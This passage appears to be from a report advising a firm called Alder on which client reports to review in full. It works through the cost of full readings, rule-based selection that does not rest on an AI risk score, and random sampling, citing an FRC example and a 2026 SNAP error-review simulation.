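The value of a full reading is roughly the chance that a serious error remains after the cheaper checks, times the chance that the reader finds it, times what the error would cost. Suppose 5% of reports still contain such an error and readers find 40% of them. If an error in a report on a large purchase would cost the client £500,000, reading that report is worth £10,000. If an error in a routine report would cost £10,000, reading it is worth £200. Four hours of a reviewer's time at £100 an hour costs £400, so only the report on the large purchase is worth reading in full. The catch rate is imprecise, but this doesn't change the decision, because even at 58% reading the routine report would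 be worth only £290.

Alder should not let a model choose the high-stakes reports by itself. In one of the FRC's examples, an AI tool scores contracts for risk and auditors test those above a threshold, while staying alert to problems in the others. But a model that mistakes the land sale for ordinary revenue may also score the supplier as low risk. Alder can avoid this with simple rules, choosing every report on a purchase above a certain price, then those in which revenue has grown unusually fast. The second rule would select the report with the land sale even if nobody had anticipated that kind of problem.

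The five random readings cover what the rules miss. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a similar choice for the US food-aid programme, comparing review of AI-flagged cases alone with a combination of flagged cases and ordinary review. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, flagged cases alone brought 17 jurisdictions to their target and the combination brought 25. When it flagged all of them, the figures were 21 and 27, and a gap remained because the AI could not detect some types of error. These results depend on assumed detection rates, but they support spending some of the review budget on work that no model has flagged.

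Random readings also let Alder estimate how common errors are in the reports it doesn't read. If 60 random readings in a year reveal no serious error, readers would probably find one in fewer than about 5% of the unread reports. But readers catch only about 40% of errors, so the true rate could still be around 12%. If that is too high for Alder's clients, Alder needs more reviewers or fewer reports.
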